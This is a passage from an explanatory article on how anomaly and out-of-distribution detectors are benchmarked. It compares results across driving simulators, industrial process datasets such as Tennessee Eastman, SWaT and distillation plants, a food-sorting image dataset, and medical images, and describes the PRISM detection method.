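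TransFuser++, which uses a camera and a laser scanner, failed in a similar way. On one blocked road, it correctly detected a vehicle ahead but planned to continue at full speed. In other cases, it did not detect an obstacle that was clearly visible in the laser data. Better obstacle detection would help only with the second kind of failure. In the first, the car also needs a rule for what to do when it detects something unfamiliar, and the perception benchmarks do not test this.

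The results come from a simulator whose images are only partly realistic, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that the results transfer directly to real roads. The average loss also depends on the mix of scenarios, and would have been larger with more blocked roads and fewer irrelevant cones.

### Which changes matter most?

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, split distribution shift into five factors: type of road, season, weather, time of day and kind of road user. They varied these in VISTA, a simulator that builds scenes from recordings of real drives. The main models trained on rural roads on dry summer days, with cars as the other road users. The tests then changed one, two or three of the factors.

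The largest drops in performance, about 31% each, came from moving from rural to urban roads and from day to night. Replacing cars with animals reduced it by about 10%, and moderate rain by about 7%. The effects did not add up when changes were combined. Some pairs partly cancelled out, while changing both season and time of day was especially harmful. A benchmark that tests one condition at a time would not measure these interactions.

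Pretrained image features helped here, as they had in the BRAVO challenge. A small vision transformer trained only on the driving data succeeded in 57% of unfamiliar conditions on average, compared with 84% when it used features from DINO, an earlier relative of DINOv2. Features from BLIP-2, an image-and-text model, raised this to 89%, but each decision then took about 2.4 seconds, during which a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 33 metres.

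## How are industrial systems tested?

Most industrial benchmarks use sensor readings from a plant to test whether a detector raises an alarm when something goes wrong. For three decades, the standard test plant was a computer simulation. Detectors do very well on the simulation but much worse on readings from real plants. Visual inspection has separate benchmarks made of product photographs, and even the best detector accepts some products that any worker would reject.

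Researchers in this field call the task anomaly detection. A fault absent from the training data is a semantic shift, while a planned change in how the plant runs is closer to a covariate shift. These benchmarks usually have no classifier whose accuracy could fall, so they measure detection and rarely robustness.

### A simulated chemical plant

James Downs and Ernest Vogel, engineers at the Eastman Chemical Company in Tennessee, published the Tennessee Eastman process in 1993 as a practice problem for control engineers. They based the simulation on a real plant but disguised its chemistry. Gases react to form two liquid products, called G and H, in a plant with five main units:

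- a reactor, where the gases combine
- a condenser, which turns part of the reactor's vapour into liquid
- a separator, which parts this liquid from the remaining gas
- a compressor, which sends the gas back to the reactor
- a stripper, which removes leftover reactants from the product.

The simulation has 53 channels. Of these, 41 are measurements, including 19 chemical concentrations as well as temperatures, pressures, flows and liquid levels. The other 12 are settings that a controller can change, mostly valve positions.

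Without control, the simulated reactor soon exceeds its safety limits and shuts down. It needs control loops that each compare a measurement with its target value (the setpoint) and adjust a valve to reduce the difference. Downs and Vogel left the design of these loops to others, so datasets made with different control schemes can contain different readings for the same fault.

The original program includes 20 faults. Seven are sudden, lasting changes, such as the loss of a feed. Five are random fluctuations, one is a slow drift in the reaction, and two are sticking valves. Downs and Vogel did not reveal the causes of the remaining five.

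### How feedback control hides a fault

One of the 20 faults is a sudden rise in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water. The reactor heats up, so the controller opens the cooling valve until the reactor's temperature is back at its setpoint. If the fault adds $d$ degrees and each extra percentage point of valve opening removes $g$ degrees, the valve ends up $d/g$ points further open. For example, if $d = 6$ and $g = 2$, it ends up three points further open.

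The fault is still there, but after a few minutes it is no longer visible in the temperature readings. A detector that receives only temperatures has just those few minutes to catch it, whereas one that also receives valve positions and cooling flows can find it later. Some simulated faults disturb the readings so little that researchers often leave them out of their averages.

### A new operating mode is not a fault

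The plant has six operating modes, which combine three ratios of G to H (equal parts, mostly G or mostly H) with either a set production rate or the maximum rate. When operators switch modes, many flows, temperatures and valve positions change at once, often by more than they do in a fault, even though the plant is working normally.

This resembles the problem of the new hospital scanner. A detector trained only on equal-parts production will probably flag mostly-G production as abnormal, and operators don't need an alarm about a change they made themselves. The usual remedy is to include every planned mode in the training data. A rarely used mode can still trigger false alarms, because many detectors flag rare data as abnormal.

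Montesuma, El Habazi and Ngolè Mboula (2025) state this assumption explicitly in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport*. Their method gives each data point some mass, which it must send to points outside its immediate neighbourhood. The farther the mass has to travel, the higher the point's anomaly score, so isolated points get high scores. This works if anomalies lie in sparsely populated regions, but ten hours of healthy operation in an unusual mode could lie in one too.

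### Several datasets with one name

A paper that reports results "on Tennessee Eastman" may have used any of several datasets:

| Version | Faults | Operating modes | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downs and Vogel, 1993 | 20 | 6 | A program that generates data |
| Richard Braatz's research group, around 2000 | 21 | 1 | One training run and one test run per fault |
| Rieth and colleagues, 2017 | 20 | 1 | 500 training runs and 500 test runs per fault |
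| Reinartz and colleagues, 2021 | 28 | 6 | Repeated runs, faults of several strengths, changes between modes |

The 21st fault is a valve stuck in its normal position. The 28-fault version uses an extended simulator from 2015 that added eight disturbances. An average over 20 faults is not comparable with an average over 28. Testing a detector on a single operating mode also does not show whether it can distinguish a new mode from a fault.

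Studies also differ in how often they sample the process. *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data* (Hartung, Franks and colleagues, 2023) used the version by Rieth and colleagues, which has one reading every three minutes over 48-hour test runs. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) ran the simulator at one reading per second and kept one every 30 seconds. A window of 20 readings therefore covers an hour in the first study and ten minutes in the second.

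### Near-perfect scores on the simulator

The 2023 study by Hartung and colleagues compared 27 methods, all based on neural networks. Most of them use the error in reconstructing readings or predicting the next ones as the score. The researchers compared them by AUPRC and F1, the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Across the 27 methods, F1 ranged from 0.907 to 0.970 and AUPRC from 0.917 to 0.991. One of them, an autoencoder that the researchers had deliberately left untrained, had an F1 of 0.933, which placed it 13th, ahead of half of the trained methods.

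Eight of the methods, including the untrained one, have the same F1 to four decimal places, 0.9333. The most likely explanation is that these eight detectors scored best when they flagged every reading. A detector that does this has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share $p$ of faulty readings, which gives $F_1 = 2p/(1+p)$. This equals 0.9333 when $p = 0.875$, but Hartung and colleagues do not report $p$.

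The high AUPRCs are also less impressive than they look, because random scores have an AUPRC of about $p$, or about 0.88 if seven eighths of the readings are faulty. Hartung and colleagues warned that the task would be considerably harder with real process data.

### SWaT and WADI

Data from physical equipment have been available since the mid-2010s, when researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design built two small water plants for security research. SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) purifies water in six stages. Its best-known dataset covers seven days of normal operation and four days that include deliberate attacks. It records 51 sensors and actuators once per second. WADI (Water Distribution) models a supply network and has more than 100 channels. Its dataset covers 14 days of normal operation and two days with attacks.

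Real pumps and sensors make these data more realistic than a simulation, but both datasets have known faults. The "normal" part of SWaT begins while the plant is still settling after start-up, so many researchers discard the first few hours. Some sensors settle at different levels in the test period even when no attack is under way. The plant also takes time to recover after an attack, but the labels return to "normal" as soon as the attack ends, so a detector that correctly flags the remaining disturbance is marked as raising a false alarm.

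A common scoring rule made matters worse. Under "point adjustment", a detector that flags one reading during an attack gets credit for the whole attack. Suppose an attack lasts ten minutes, or 600 readings, and a detector flags 1% of all readings at random. The chance that it hits the attack at least once is

$$1 - 0.99^{600} \approx 0.998$$

If attacks make up 12% of the test data, this random detector has an F1 of about 0.96. In 2022, Siwon Kim and colleagues showed that random scores can beat published methods under this rule. High F1 scores on SWaT or WADI therefore mean little unless the paper explains how hits were counted.

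Simple methods can also do well on such data. Blakely cites work by Kravchik and Shabtai in which principal component analysis detected most attacks in three public industrial datasets after suitable data preparation. Unlike the operators of these testbeds, those of the sodium test loop in Blakely's own study did not record their data for security research.

### Data from distillation plants

Chemical companies have plenty of process data but seldom release them. In *NoBOOM*, Wagner, Hartung and colleagues (2025) published what they describe as the first collection of real chemical process data for anomaly detection. It includes labelled readings from a process running at BASF, the German chemical company, and from laboratory and pilot plants. BASF did not allow them to share every detail of its process, and Werner, Arweiler and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Batch Distillation Process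 Simulation for a Large Hybrid Dataset*, note that the industrial data have far fewer annotations than the academic data. These gaps make it hardest to trace a missed alarm to its cause in the industrial data, the most realistic part of the collection.

The laboratory data come from batch distillation, which separates a liquid mixture by boiling it and collecting the vapour. For *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025), Arweiler, Jungjohann and colleagues built a glass column above a two-litre vessel and ran 119 experiments of one to eight hours each. They recorded data from 18 sensors and 13 actuators every second, and added video, sound and chemical analyses. In some runs they deliberately changed a heater or pump setting, corrupted a sensor signal, or added a substance that makes the liquid foam.

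Most of the experiments with faults also have a matching fault-free experiment. Several medical and driving benchmarks lack this kind of control. If a detector flags the run with the fault but not the matching run, neither the mixture nor the operating point can explain the alarm.

The labels divide most faults into three phases. In the blind phase, the fault has begun but no sensor shows it yet. The anomalous phase lasts from the first visible effect until the researchers remove the cause. The recovery phase then lasts until the plant is back to normal. In one run, the researchers raised the pressure setpoint from 500 to 700 millibars at 14:55:05. The effect became visible 26 seconds later, and they reversed the change at 14:58:00.

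Scores depend on how a benchmark treats the blind and recovery phases. During the blind phase, the fault has not yet affected the readings, so no detector can find it, and counting this phase as missed detections penalises all detectors equally. The recovery phase is harder to score because the cause is gone but the plant is still disturbed, sometimes for half an hour. The phase boundaries are approximate because one expert judged by eye when each effect began and ended.

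Arweiler and colleagues say that in preliminary tests, methods that had done excellently on Tennessee Eastman gave "only very poor results" on this plant, but they do not report the scores. A 2026 model built for the batch data, which combines eight kinds of recording, had an AUROC of 83 on individual time windows, so the faults are detectable.

Werner and colleagues then simulated the same column. They calibrated the simulation on one experiment and used it to predict the others, producing simulated versions of 115 of the 119 experiments. The other four involve liquids that separate into two layers, which the simulation does not cover. Only 36 of the 71 confirmed faults have simulated versions, because the simulation cannot reproduce foam or a drifting sensor.

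They did not test any detectors, but researchers could use this hybrid dataset to train and test a detector on the simulated column, do the same on the real one, and attribute most of the difference in results to the simulation. Earlier data did not allow this because Tennessee Eastman and a real plant differ in process, equipment and faults.

### Thirty methods on a pilot plant

The largest comparison so far uses continuous distillation, in which liquid flows in and products flow out without interruption. The data come from a pilot plant in Straubing, Germany, that can process five tonnes a year. According to *Steady state time series data from a continuous distillation plant* (2025), they cover 28 experiments and 630 hours. Some experiments used only water, some used a mixture of butanol and water, and some produced OME, a group of compounds formed by a reaction inside the column.

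*Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 deep-learning methods and four classical ones on these three datasets and on the simulator. The faults, some spontaneous and others induced by the researchers, included clogging, overheating, broken instruments and operator errors. Each method had up to 24 hours of computing time and was scored on how well the intervals it flagged overlapped with the true ones.

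| Dataset | Faulty share of test data | Mean F1 | Best F1 | Mean AUPRC | Best AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 25% | 0.428 | 0.531 | 0.216 | 0.323 |
| Butanol and water | 41% | 0.538 | 0.624 | 0.376 | 0.445 |
| OME | 36% | 0.629 | 0.718 | 0.491 | 0.597 |
| Simulator | not given | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.906 | 0.961 |

The average F1 across the three real datasets was 0.532, and the average AUPRC was 0.361. The simulator scores are lower than in 2023, when the average F1 was 0.935. This is probably because the newer study scores intervals instead of single readings.

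Hartung and colleagues give three reasons for the gap between the simulator and the plant. Real faults develop gradually, feedback control hides them, and the sensors are 5 to 20 times as noisy as in the simulation. All three are plausible, but the simulated process also has control loops, and one of its faults is a slow drift. The study doesn't measure how much each reason contributes.

The share of faulty readings probably explains part of the gap in AUPRC. If each reading were scored separately, random scores would have a fairly high AUPRC on the simulator, where most readings are faulty, but only about 0.25 on the water data and 0.41 on the butanol data. The mean AUPRCs on these last two datasets are below both values. The comparison is rough because the study scores overlapping intervals, but it suggests that many of the methods did little better than chance on the water and butanol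 data.

Labels can also distort the simulator scores. In one example from the 2026 study's supporting information, a whole simulated run is labelled faulty, although the pressure changes visibly only after about 170 readings, or eight and a half hours. A detector that correctly raises no alarm before then would lose recall.

### Which methods did best on the pilot plant?

Hartung and colleagues conclude that deep learning beats classical methods on real data, because the best deep method had a higher F1 than the best classical one on each dataset. But they tested 26 deep methods and four classical ones, so the deep group had more chances to produce the top score. Deep learning shows no such advantage on average. The classical methods had a mean F1 of 0.548, within 0.02 of the best deep family, and the highest mean AUPRC of any family (0.384).

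The best methods also differed between datasets. LSTM-2S2-P, which predicts the next readings with a recurrent network, ranked 28th of 30 by F1 on the simulator and 28th again on OME, but first on both butanol and water. LSTM-VAE, an autoencoder that learns a probability distribution, ranked first on the simulator and OME but 23rd on butanol.

The published ranks of all 30 methods give these rank correlations with the simulator:

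| Real dataset | By F1 | By AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Butanol and water | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| OME | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Water | 0.08 | −0.63 |

The ranking of methods on the simulator somewhat predicted their ranking on OME, but barely predicted it on butanol. Methods with a high AUPRC on the simulator tended to have a low AUPRC on the water data. AUPRC and F1 can also rank methods differently on the same dataset. GenAD had the best AUPRC on OME but the second-worst F1, which may mean that it ordered the readings well but used a poor threshold.

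### A simulator and a sodium loop

An October 2026 study from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States reached a more hopeful conclusion about rankings. Blakely tested 11 detectors on the Tennessee Eastman simulator and on a real test facility with 143 channels that circulates liquid sodium, a coolant in some nuclear reactors. The tests used disturbances that represent cyberattacks, at four levels of severity. Blakely used nine disturbances on the sodium loop, seven of which were also possible on the simulator.

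F1 and AUPRC do not show how a detector performs at a false-alarm rate that operators could tolerate. Blakely therefore capped each detector's false alarms in advance at 0.1% of normal readings, or about three a day for a detector that decides every 30 seconds. The main results are for the second-lowest severity, which does not trigger simple limit alarms.

The detectors belong to four families. The classical ones include principal component analysis, and the neural ones are an autoencoder and a recurrent network. Dependency detectors look for broken relationships between channels, while causal detectors first try to learn which channels influence which. The next table averages Blakely's results over the seven shared disturbances, using the best detector in each family for each disturbance:

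| Family | Disturbed readings flagged, simulator | Disturbed readings flagged, sodium loop |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 86% | 72% |
| Causal | 83% | 29% |
| Dependency | 69% | 15% |
| Neural | 49% | 4% |

Detection rates were lower on the sodium loop than on the simulator, but the size of the drop varied widely between families. The classical family flagged every disturbed reading for six of the seven disturbances on the simulator and for five on the sodium loop. The neural family's detection rate fell from 49% to almost zero. No family detected the remaining disturbance on either system. Comparing the best member of each family favours the classical family, which has four members here while the others have two each, but this is unlikely to explain a 68-point difference on the sodium loop.

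The detectors' ranking carried over from simulator to plant better than their rates did. Spearman's rank correlation between the two systems was 0.745 by AUROC and 0.650 at the 0.1% budget, but only 0.340 at the 5% budget. The 0.1% figure excludes one detector, which Blakely left out because its scores were too coarse for such a strict threshold. Even at that budget, about 22% of detector pairs were in opposite order on the two systems.

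These correlations are uncertain because they are based on only 10 or 11 detectors. A test across all the alarm budgets gave a p-value of about 0.02, but the p-value rose to about 0.16 when Blakely used only the second-lowest severity. He claims that the association is positive, but not that it is statistically significant.

Blakely suggests that the rankings held up here but not on the distillation data because of what the detectors had to find. He used the same disturbances on both systems, while Hartung and colleagues used different faults for each process. His data support this explanation, since detector rankings agreed more closely between the two systems than between two disturbances on the same system. If he is right, a simulator can help to choose a detector when the simulated faults resemble those expected in the plant. But the two studies also used different detectors and scores,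 so the explanation is still tentative.

Several other limits affect the comparison:

- One system is a simulated chemical process and the other a real sodium loop, so the study cannot tell whether simulation or the type of process caused the losses.
- The test periods lie within the training periods, and the thresholds also come from training data. The results therefore don't show how the detectors would perform on later data.
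- Four of the detectors received only 20 to 30 channels, because the full set would have taken too long to process.
- None of the disturbances adapted to the detectors, as a capable attacker might.
- The sodium loop ran steadily in 96% of the labelled segments, with no start-ups or shutdowns.

Blakely thinks the last point could reverse the ranking of the families. Classical methods compare readings with one fixed description of normal operation, which suits a steady plant. In a plant that often starts up, shuts down or changes products, he expects neural networks to do better because they can learn several kinds of normal operation. His data contain too few such periods to test this.

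### Visual inspection

Factories also use cameras to find defective products. The best-known datasets, MVTec AD and VisA, contain photographs of good and defective items from 15 and 12 categories respectively. According to *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025), new methods often lose much of their performance in production or need an impractical amount of computing power. MVTec AD and VisA also only test whether a system can tell good items from defective ones, not whether a system that sorts products into many classes would recognise an item that belongs to none of them.

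*ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) presents a dataset built for this purpose, with about 3.1 million photographs of small objects in 444 classes. The photographs come from a prototype of an industrial sorting machine, in which objects slide down a chute and a camera captures them in free fall against a blue background. Of the classes, 387 are food and 57 are other materials, such as glass, stones and cigarette butts. Each photograph shows a different object. To prevent familiar objects from ending up in the OOD data, as they do in some ImageNet test sets, Krumpl and colleagues bought pure batches, ran one class at a time and cleaned the machine in between.

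The benchmark has four tasks. The classifiers learn to sort 7 kinds of almond product, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 kinds of seeds and kernels, or 324 kinds of undamaged food. The OOD data come in four groups:

- near-OOD, all the other food classes, which for the 324-class task are mostly damaged or substandard products
- far-OOD, materials that are not food
- "extreme" OOD, everyday photographs from ImageNet and three other collections
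- synthetic OOD, 25 kinds of artificial image that imitate problems such as camera failures and corrupted data.

For tuning, the detectors could use images from six non-food classes that do not occur in the test.

### What 22 detectors accepted

The classifiers were right on 93–96% of familiar images. Krumpl and colleagues attached 22 post-hoc detectors to them and averaged the results over the four tasks, two network architectures and three random seeds. The last two columns show the share of near-OOD objects that the detector accepts when its threshold lets through 95% or 99% of good products:

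| Detector | AUROC, near-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD | AUROC, extreme | Accepted at 95% | Accepted at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 88.1 | 94.0 | 99.99 | 36% | 55% |
| OpenMax | 86.5 | 90.5 | 95.2 | 44% | 80% |
| ViM | 85.5 | 93.6 | 97.1 | 45% | 67% |
| Nearest neighbour | 84.3 | 92.5 | 96.3 | 44% | 66% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 79.9 | 85.9 | 81.0 | 69% | 88% |
| Energy | 77.6 | 84.7 | 69.3 | 60% | 79% |

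Krumpl and colleagues argue for the 99% threshold because a food company would rarely agree to throw away 5% of its good products. The threshold also affects how methods compare. At 95%, OpenMax, which estimates the chance that an input belongs to none of the known classes, does about as well as ViM, but at 99% it accepts many more foreign objects. OpenMax has the second-highest AUROC in the near-OOD column, so AUROC alone would not have shown this weakness.

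GRAM did best in every category, although it had been one of the weaker methods on ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5. Detectors that use the network's features generally did better than those that use only its outputs. The energy score did worse on everyday photographs than on unfamiliar foods, so images labelled "extreme" are not always easier to detect than those labelled "near".

With a threshold that accepted 95% of almond products, GRAM also accepted 93% of rye flakes, which look similar to some almond products, but also 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts. Larger networks, including CLIP, did not clearly improve results on the near-OOD and far-OOD groups.

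The shared camera, lighting and background make the near-OOD and far-OOD tests better controlled than many medical ones, because a detector can't succeed just by recognising a different scanner. The everyday photographs lack the blue background, which gives detectors an easy clue, so it is surprising that so many did badly on them. Because the classes were run one at a time, small changes in lighting or dust between runs would coincide with changes of class and could give detectors a subtler clue. All the product images come from one machine, so the benchmark can't show whether a classifier or detector would still work after a factory replaced its camera.

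## Does a detector that ranks high in one domain rank high in another?

A detector that ranks high on medical images often ranks high on industrial images too. Published results conflict on whether the same is true of everyday photographs and medical images, mainly because researchers used two different versions of the same ImageNet network. Much of the evidence comes from a September 2026 study in which Krumpl and colleagues ran 22 existing detectors and their own method, PRISM, on OpenOOD, OpenMIBOOD and ICONIC-444.

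### Twenty-three detectors on three benchmarks

The natural-image tasks were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The medical tasks were OpenMIBOOD's tumour slides, keyhole surgery and brain MRI, and the industrial ones were ICONIC-444's four sorting tasks. Krumpl and colleagues left out OpenMIBOOD's covariate-shifted data, so the comparison doesn't cover images of familiar classes taken with a new scanner.

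They divided the OOD data into near, far and extreme groups, and added an extreme group where a benchmark had none. The brain-scan classifier, for example, also received handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Each group counts for a third of a task's score. These are some of the average AUROCs:

| Detector | Natural | Medical | Industrial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 90.36 | 94.86 | 96.56 | 93.92 |
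| Mahalanobis++ | 87.16 | 84.09 | 96.12 | 89.13 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers (MDSEns) | 74.82 | 98.41 | 93.81 | 89.01 |
| GRAM | 87.46 | 75.12 | 97.55 | 86.71 |
| Residual | 74.24 | 85.40 | 86.24 | 81.96 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 81.49 | 57.82 | 73.06 | 70.79 |

A detector that ranks high in one domain can do poorly in another. The all-layer Mahalanobis detector had the best medical score, 98.41, but scored only 54.41 on ImageNet, hardly better than guessing. GRAM was the best on industrial images, but its medical average combines very different scores, including 89.5 on tumour slides and 36.5 on surgery.

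### How closely do the rankings agree?

Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on this. If a detector's ranks in two domains differ by $d$, and there are $n$ detectors, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The residual score ranks 19th of the 22 existing detectors on natural images and 2nd on medical ones, so $d = 17$ and $d^2 = 289$. Over all 22, the squared differences add up to 1,442, which gives a correlation of 0.19. The correlations below are a new calculation from the published AUROCs, not figures from the paper, and they leave out PRISM:

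| Domains | All test groups | Near-OOD only |
|---|---|---|
| Natural and medical | 0.19 | −0.03 |
| Natural and industrial | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Medical and industrial | 0.77 | 0.81 |

With 22 detectors, a correlation of 0.19 is too small to distinguish from no relationship, so on near-OOD data a detector's rank on natural images gives no indication of its rank on medical images. Rankings on medical and industrial images agree much more closely. They still agree when the industrial classifiers use other architectures, with a correlation of 0.73 for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, and 0.45 for a small transformer.

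Rankings can differ just as much within a domain. The correlation is 0.49 between the tumour and surgery tasks, and −0.29 between CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which are both collections of everyday photographs.

### Two versions of the same ImageNet network

In 2025 Gutbrod and colleagues compared detectors on OpenMIBOOD and ImageNet and found that the rankings were close to reversed. Detectors that use features did better on medical images, while those that use the classifier's outputs did better on ImageNet. ViM came closest to doing well on both, with near-OOD AUROCs of 80.7 on medical images and 72.1 on ImageNet. Seventeen detectors have near-OOD scores in both OpenMIBOOD and OpenOOD v1.5, and their rank correlation is −0.43, so a detector that ranked high on ImageNet was, if anything, more likely to rank low on medical images.

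The 2026 comparison doesn't show this reversal, and its ImageNet scores look odd beside those that Zhang and colleagues published for OpenOOD v1.5. Several output-based detectors have collapsed, while the single-layer Mahalanobis detector has improved by about 20 points:

| Detector | Near-OOD, v1.5 | Near-OOD, 2026 | Far-OOD, v1.5 | Far-OOD, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.0 | 72.5 | 85.2 | 81.5 |
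| Energy | 75.9 | 54.4 | 89.5 | 51.4 |
| ReAct | 77.4 | 65.1 | 93.7 | 69.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 71.1 | 70.6 | 90.2 | 88.7 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 55.4 | 76.5 | 74.3 | 93.7 |

Both studies used the same test sets, and differences in code probably don't explain the discrepancy for most of these detectors. On CIFAR-10, both studies used the official OpenOOD classifiers, and their near-OOD scores for maximum softmax probability, energy and single-layer Mahalanobis agree to within 0.2 points.

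Both ImageNet classifiers are ResNet-50s, but with different weights. Krumpl and colleagues used the newer weights from the TorchVision library. Zhang and colleagues don't say which TorchVision version they used, but its accuracy of 76.2% matches the original weights, whereas the newer ones reach about 81%. In an earlier study of 56 training recipes, Krumpl and colleagues found that the newer TorchVision recipe was one of the worst for detection and harmed output-based scores most.

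Thirteen detectors appear in both studies. Their medical and industrial scores can stay fixed while the ImageNet scores come from one set of weights or the other:

| Source of ImageNet scores | Correlation with medical | Correlation with industrial |
|---|---|---|
| Newer weights (2026) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Original weights (v1.5) | −0.49 | −0.62 |

These figures use only the near-OOD and far-OOD groups for ImageNet, because v1.5 has no extreme group. GRAM and the all-layer Mahalanobis detector may not belong on the list, because their CIFAR-10 scores differ by about 25 points between the studies even though the classifiers are the same. Without these two detectors, the correlation with medical images still changes sign, from 0.61 to −0.28, and so does the correlation with industrial images, from 0.85 to −0.47.

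So whether an ImageNet ranking carries over to medicine or industry depends on a choice of weights that most leaderboard readers would not notice. The correlations of 0.19 and 0.64 also depend on this choice, because ImageNet supplies a third of the natural-image average. The correlation of 0.77 between medical and industrial images does not involve ImageNet classifiers, which is a reason to trust it more.

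### Why do the rankings change?

Gutbrod and colleagues suggested that feature-based detectors suit medical images because these images vary less than those in ImageNet. The average standard deviation of pixel brightness is 0.148 for their tumour images and 0.149 for their surgical ones, compared with 0.226 for ImageNet. Less varied images might produce more compact features, which would make unusual inputs easier to spot. They offered this idea as a starting point for research and did not test it.

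The later results count against pixel variance as the main cause. GRAM scored 53 points lower on surgery than on tumours, though the two datasets have almost the same variance. And on ImageNet, the single-layer Mahalanobis detector overtook energy when only the network's weights, not the images, changed.

Their other suggestion, that medical datasets have few classes, has more support. A classifier with two or three outputs reduces each image to two or three numbers, which leaves little room for anything unusual to show. Seven tasks in the 2026 comparison used the same architecture, ResNet-18:

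| Task | Classes | Energy | Mahalanobis, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almond products | 7 | 64.5 | 97.0 |
| Surgical instruments | 7 | 32.9 | 73.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 87.5 | 88.7 |
| Wheat varieties | 12 | 26.1 | 98.6 |
| Seeds and kernels | 29 | 84.4 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 81.0 | 63.8 |
| Undamaged food | 324 | 94.1 | 89.0 |

Energy beats the Mahalanobis detector only on the two tasks with at least 100 classes, but the number of classes cannot be the only factor. Energy does very badly on ImageNet's 1,000 classes with the newer weights. It also does far worse with 12 varieties of wheat than with 7 almond products, perhaps because the wheat varieties look so alike. The tasks also differ in their images and OOD data, so isolating the effect of the number of classes would require training classifiers on larger and smaller subsets of the same classes.

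The tumour slides showed that the all-layer Mahalanobis detector owes much of its success in medicine to differences in equipment, which tend to show in early layers. On those slides, it had a near-OOD AUROC of 90.6, compared with 63.2 for the single-layer version. It lost this advantage on ICONIC-444's industrial near-OOD images, all taken by one camera, where it scored 87.9 and the single-layer version 89.1. Early layers can still help when the camera stays the same, since GRAM also reads several layers and had the best near-OOD score on ICONIC-444, 94.3.

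Tuning is the more likely reason that the all-layer detector failed on ImageNet. Equipment does not explain the failure, because the detector scored 54.7 on handwritten digits, which look nothing like photographs, while the single-layer version scored 99.8. The all-layer detector's weights depend on the OOD examples used to set them. In tests by Krumpl and colleagues, calibration gave more weight to shallow layers for some tumour data, intermediate layers for some surgical data and deeper layers for ImageNet. Even the two near-OOD datasets for ImageNet led to different weights.

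Tuning explains only part of why rankings differ between domains. Excluding the all-layer detector raises the correlation between natural and medical images from 0.19 to 0.30. The single-layer Mahalanobis detector has no settings to tune, yet it ranks 12th on natural images and 4th on medical ones.

Mislabelled test data may also contribute. Krumpl and colleagues inspected the OOD images that PRISM scored as most familiar. In the ImageNet tests, many of these images showed something in or close to an ImageNet class. One near-OOD class is "hot air balloon", although ImageNet has a "balloon" class, and a photograph labelled "black olives" shows a pizza, which is also an ImageNet class. They found little of this in the surgical and almond examples they inspected, where the mistakes mostly involved blur or similar shapes and colours. A detector that is good at recognising ImageNet classes would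 therefore lose points on the ImageNet tests but not on the surgical and almond tests.

### How PRISM works

PRISM uses several layers without having to decide which to trust. Multi-layer detectors usually compute a score at each layer and then combine the scores. PRISM combines the features first and computes one score from the result:

1. It takes the features from several depths of the network, such as the ends of the four main stages of a ResNet, and averages each over all positions in the image. This leaves one list of numbers per layer.
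2. It scales each list to length one, so that a layer with large values cannot drown out the others, and joins the lists into a single vector $z(x)$.
3. It applies principal component analysis to the training images' vectors and keeps the 512 main directions, which form the matrix $W$. A new image has the coordinates $u(x) = W^\top(z(x) - \mu)$ along these directions, where $\mu$ is the training average.
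4. It measures the Mahalanobis distance from $u(x)$ to the nearest class average.
5. It measures how much of the vector lies outside the main directions, and multiplies the two results.

In symbols, with higher scores for more suspicious images:

$$S(x) = \min_c \, (u - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (u - \mu_c) \; \times \; \left( \lVert z - \mu \rVert^2 - \lVert u \rVert^2 \right)$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma$ are the class averages and shared covariance of the training images' coordinates. The bracket is the residual. By Pythagoras's theorem, it equals the squared distance from the training average minus the part along the main directions.

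Multiplying the distance by the residual avoids having to choose a weight for each. If every residual were ten times as large, every score would be too, and the order of the images would stay the same. With a sum, the larger part would dominate unless somebody rescaled it. The drawback of multiplying is that an image has to be unusual in both ways to get a very high score. An image with a distance of 10 and a residual of 0.1 scores 1, while one with a distance of 2 and a residual of 1 scores 2.

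All the statistics come from in-distribution training data. Krumpl and colleagues kept the 512 directions for every task. The method adds less than 1% to the running time of a ResNet-50 on batches of at least 16 images.

### Which parts of PRISM matter?

Krumpl and colleagues tested the distance and the residual separately, using ImageNet alone for natural images and averaging over several architectures where they had them:

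| Score | ImageNet | Medical | Industrial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 89.94 | 91.42 | 95.21 | 92.19 |
| Residual only | 76.39 | 95.72 | 93.82 | 88.64 |
| Product of both | 89.88 | 94.86 | 95.67 | 93.47 |

The distance alone is slightly better than the product of distance and residual on ImageNet, and the residual alone is better on medical images. The product has the best average performance because it is never far behind the better of the two. That makes it suitable for unknown conditions, but a hospital that only needs a detector for its own images might do better with the residual.

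Most of the improvement comes from joining the layers. Mahalanobis++, which uses a single layer, averaged 88.37 in these tests. An ordinary Mahalanobis distance on the joined features averaged 92.81, so the main directions and the residual add less than a point. Scoring each layer separately and averaging the scores gave 90.12. Without the scaling in step 2, the result fell to 87.87. The average stayed between 93.0 and 93.5 when the number of main directions varied from 128 to 768.

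PRISM's overall average of 93.92 is evidence that one configuration can work across all three kinds of image. However, its developers ran the comparison and chose the benchmarks, including ICONIC-444, which they had built. The extreme group also raises the average, since PRISM scored above 99 on that group in nearly every task.

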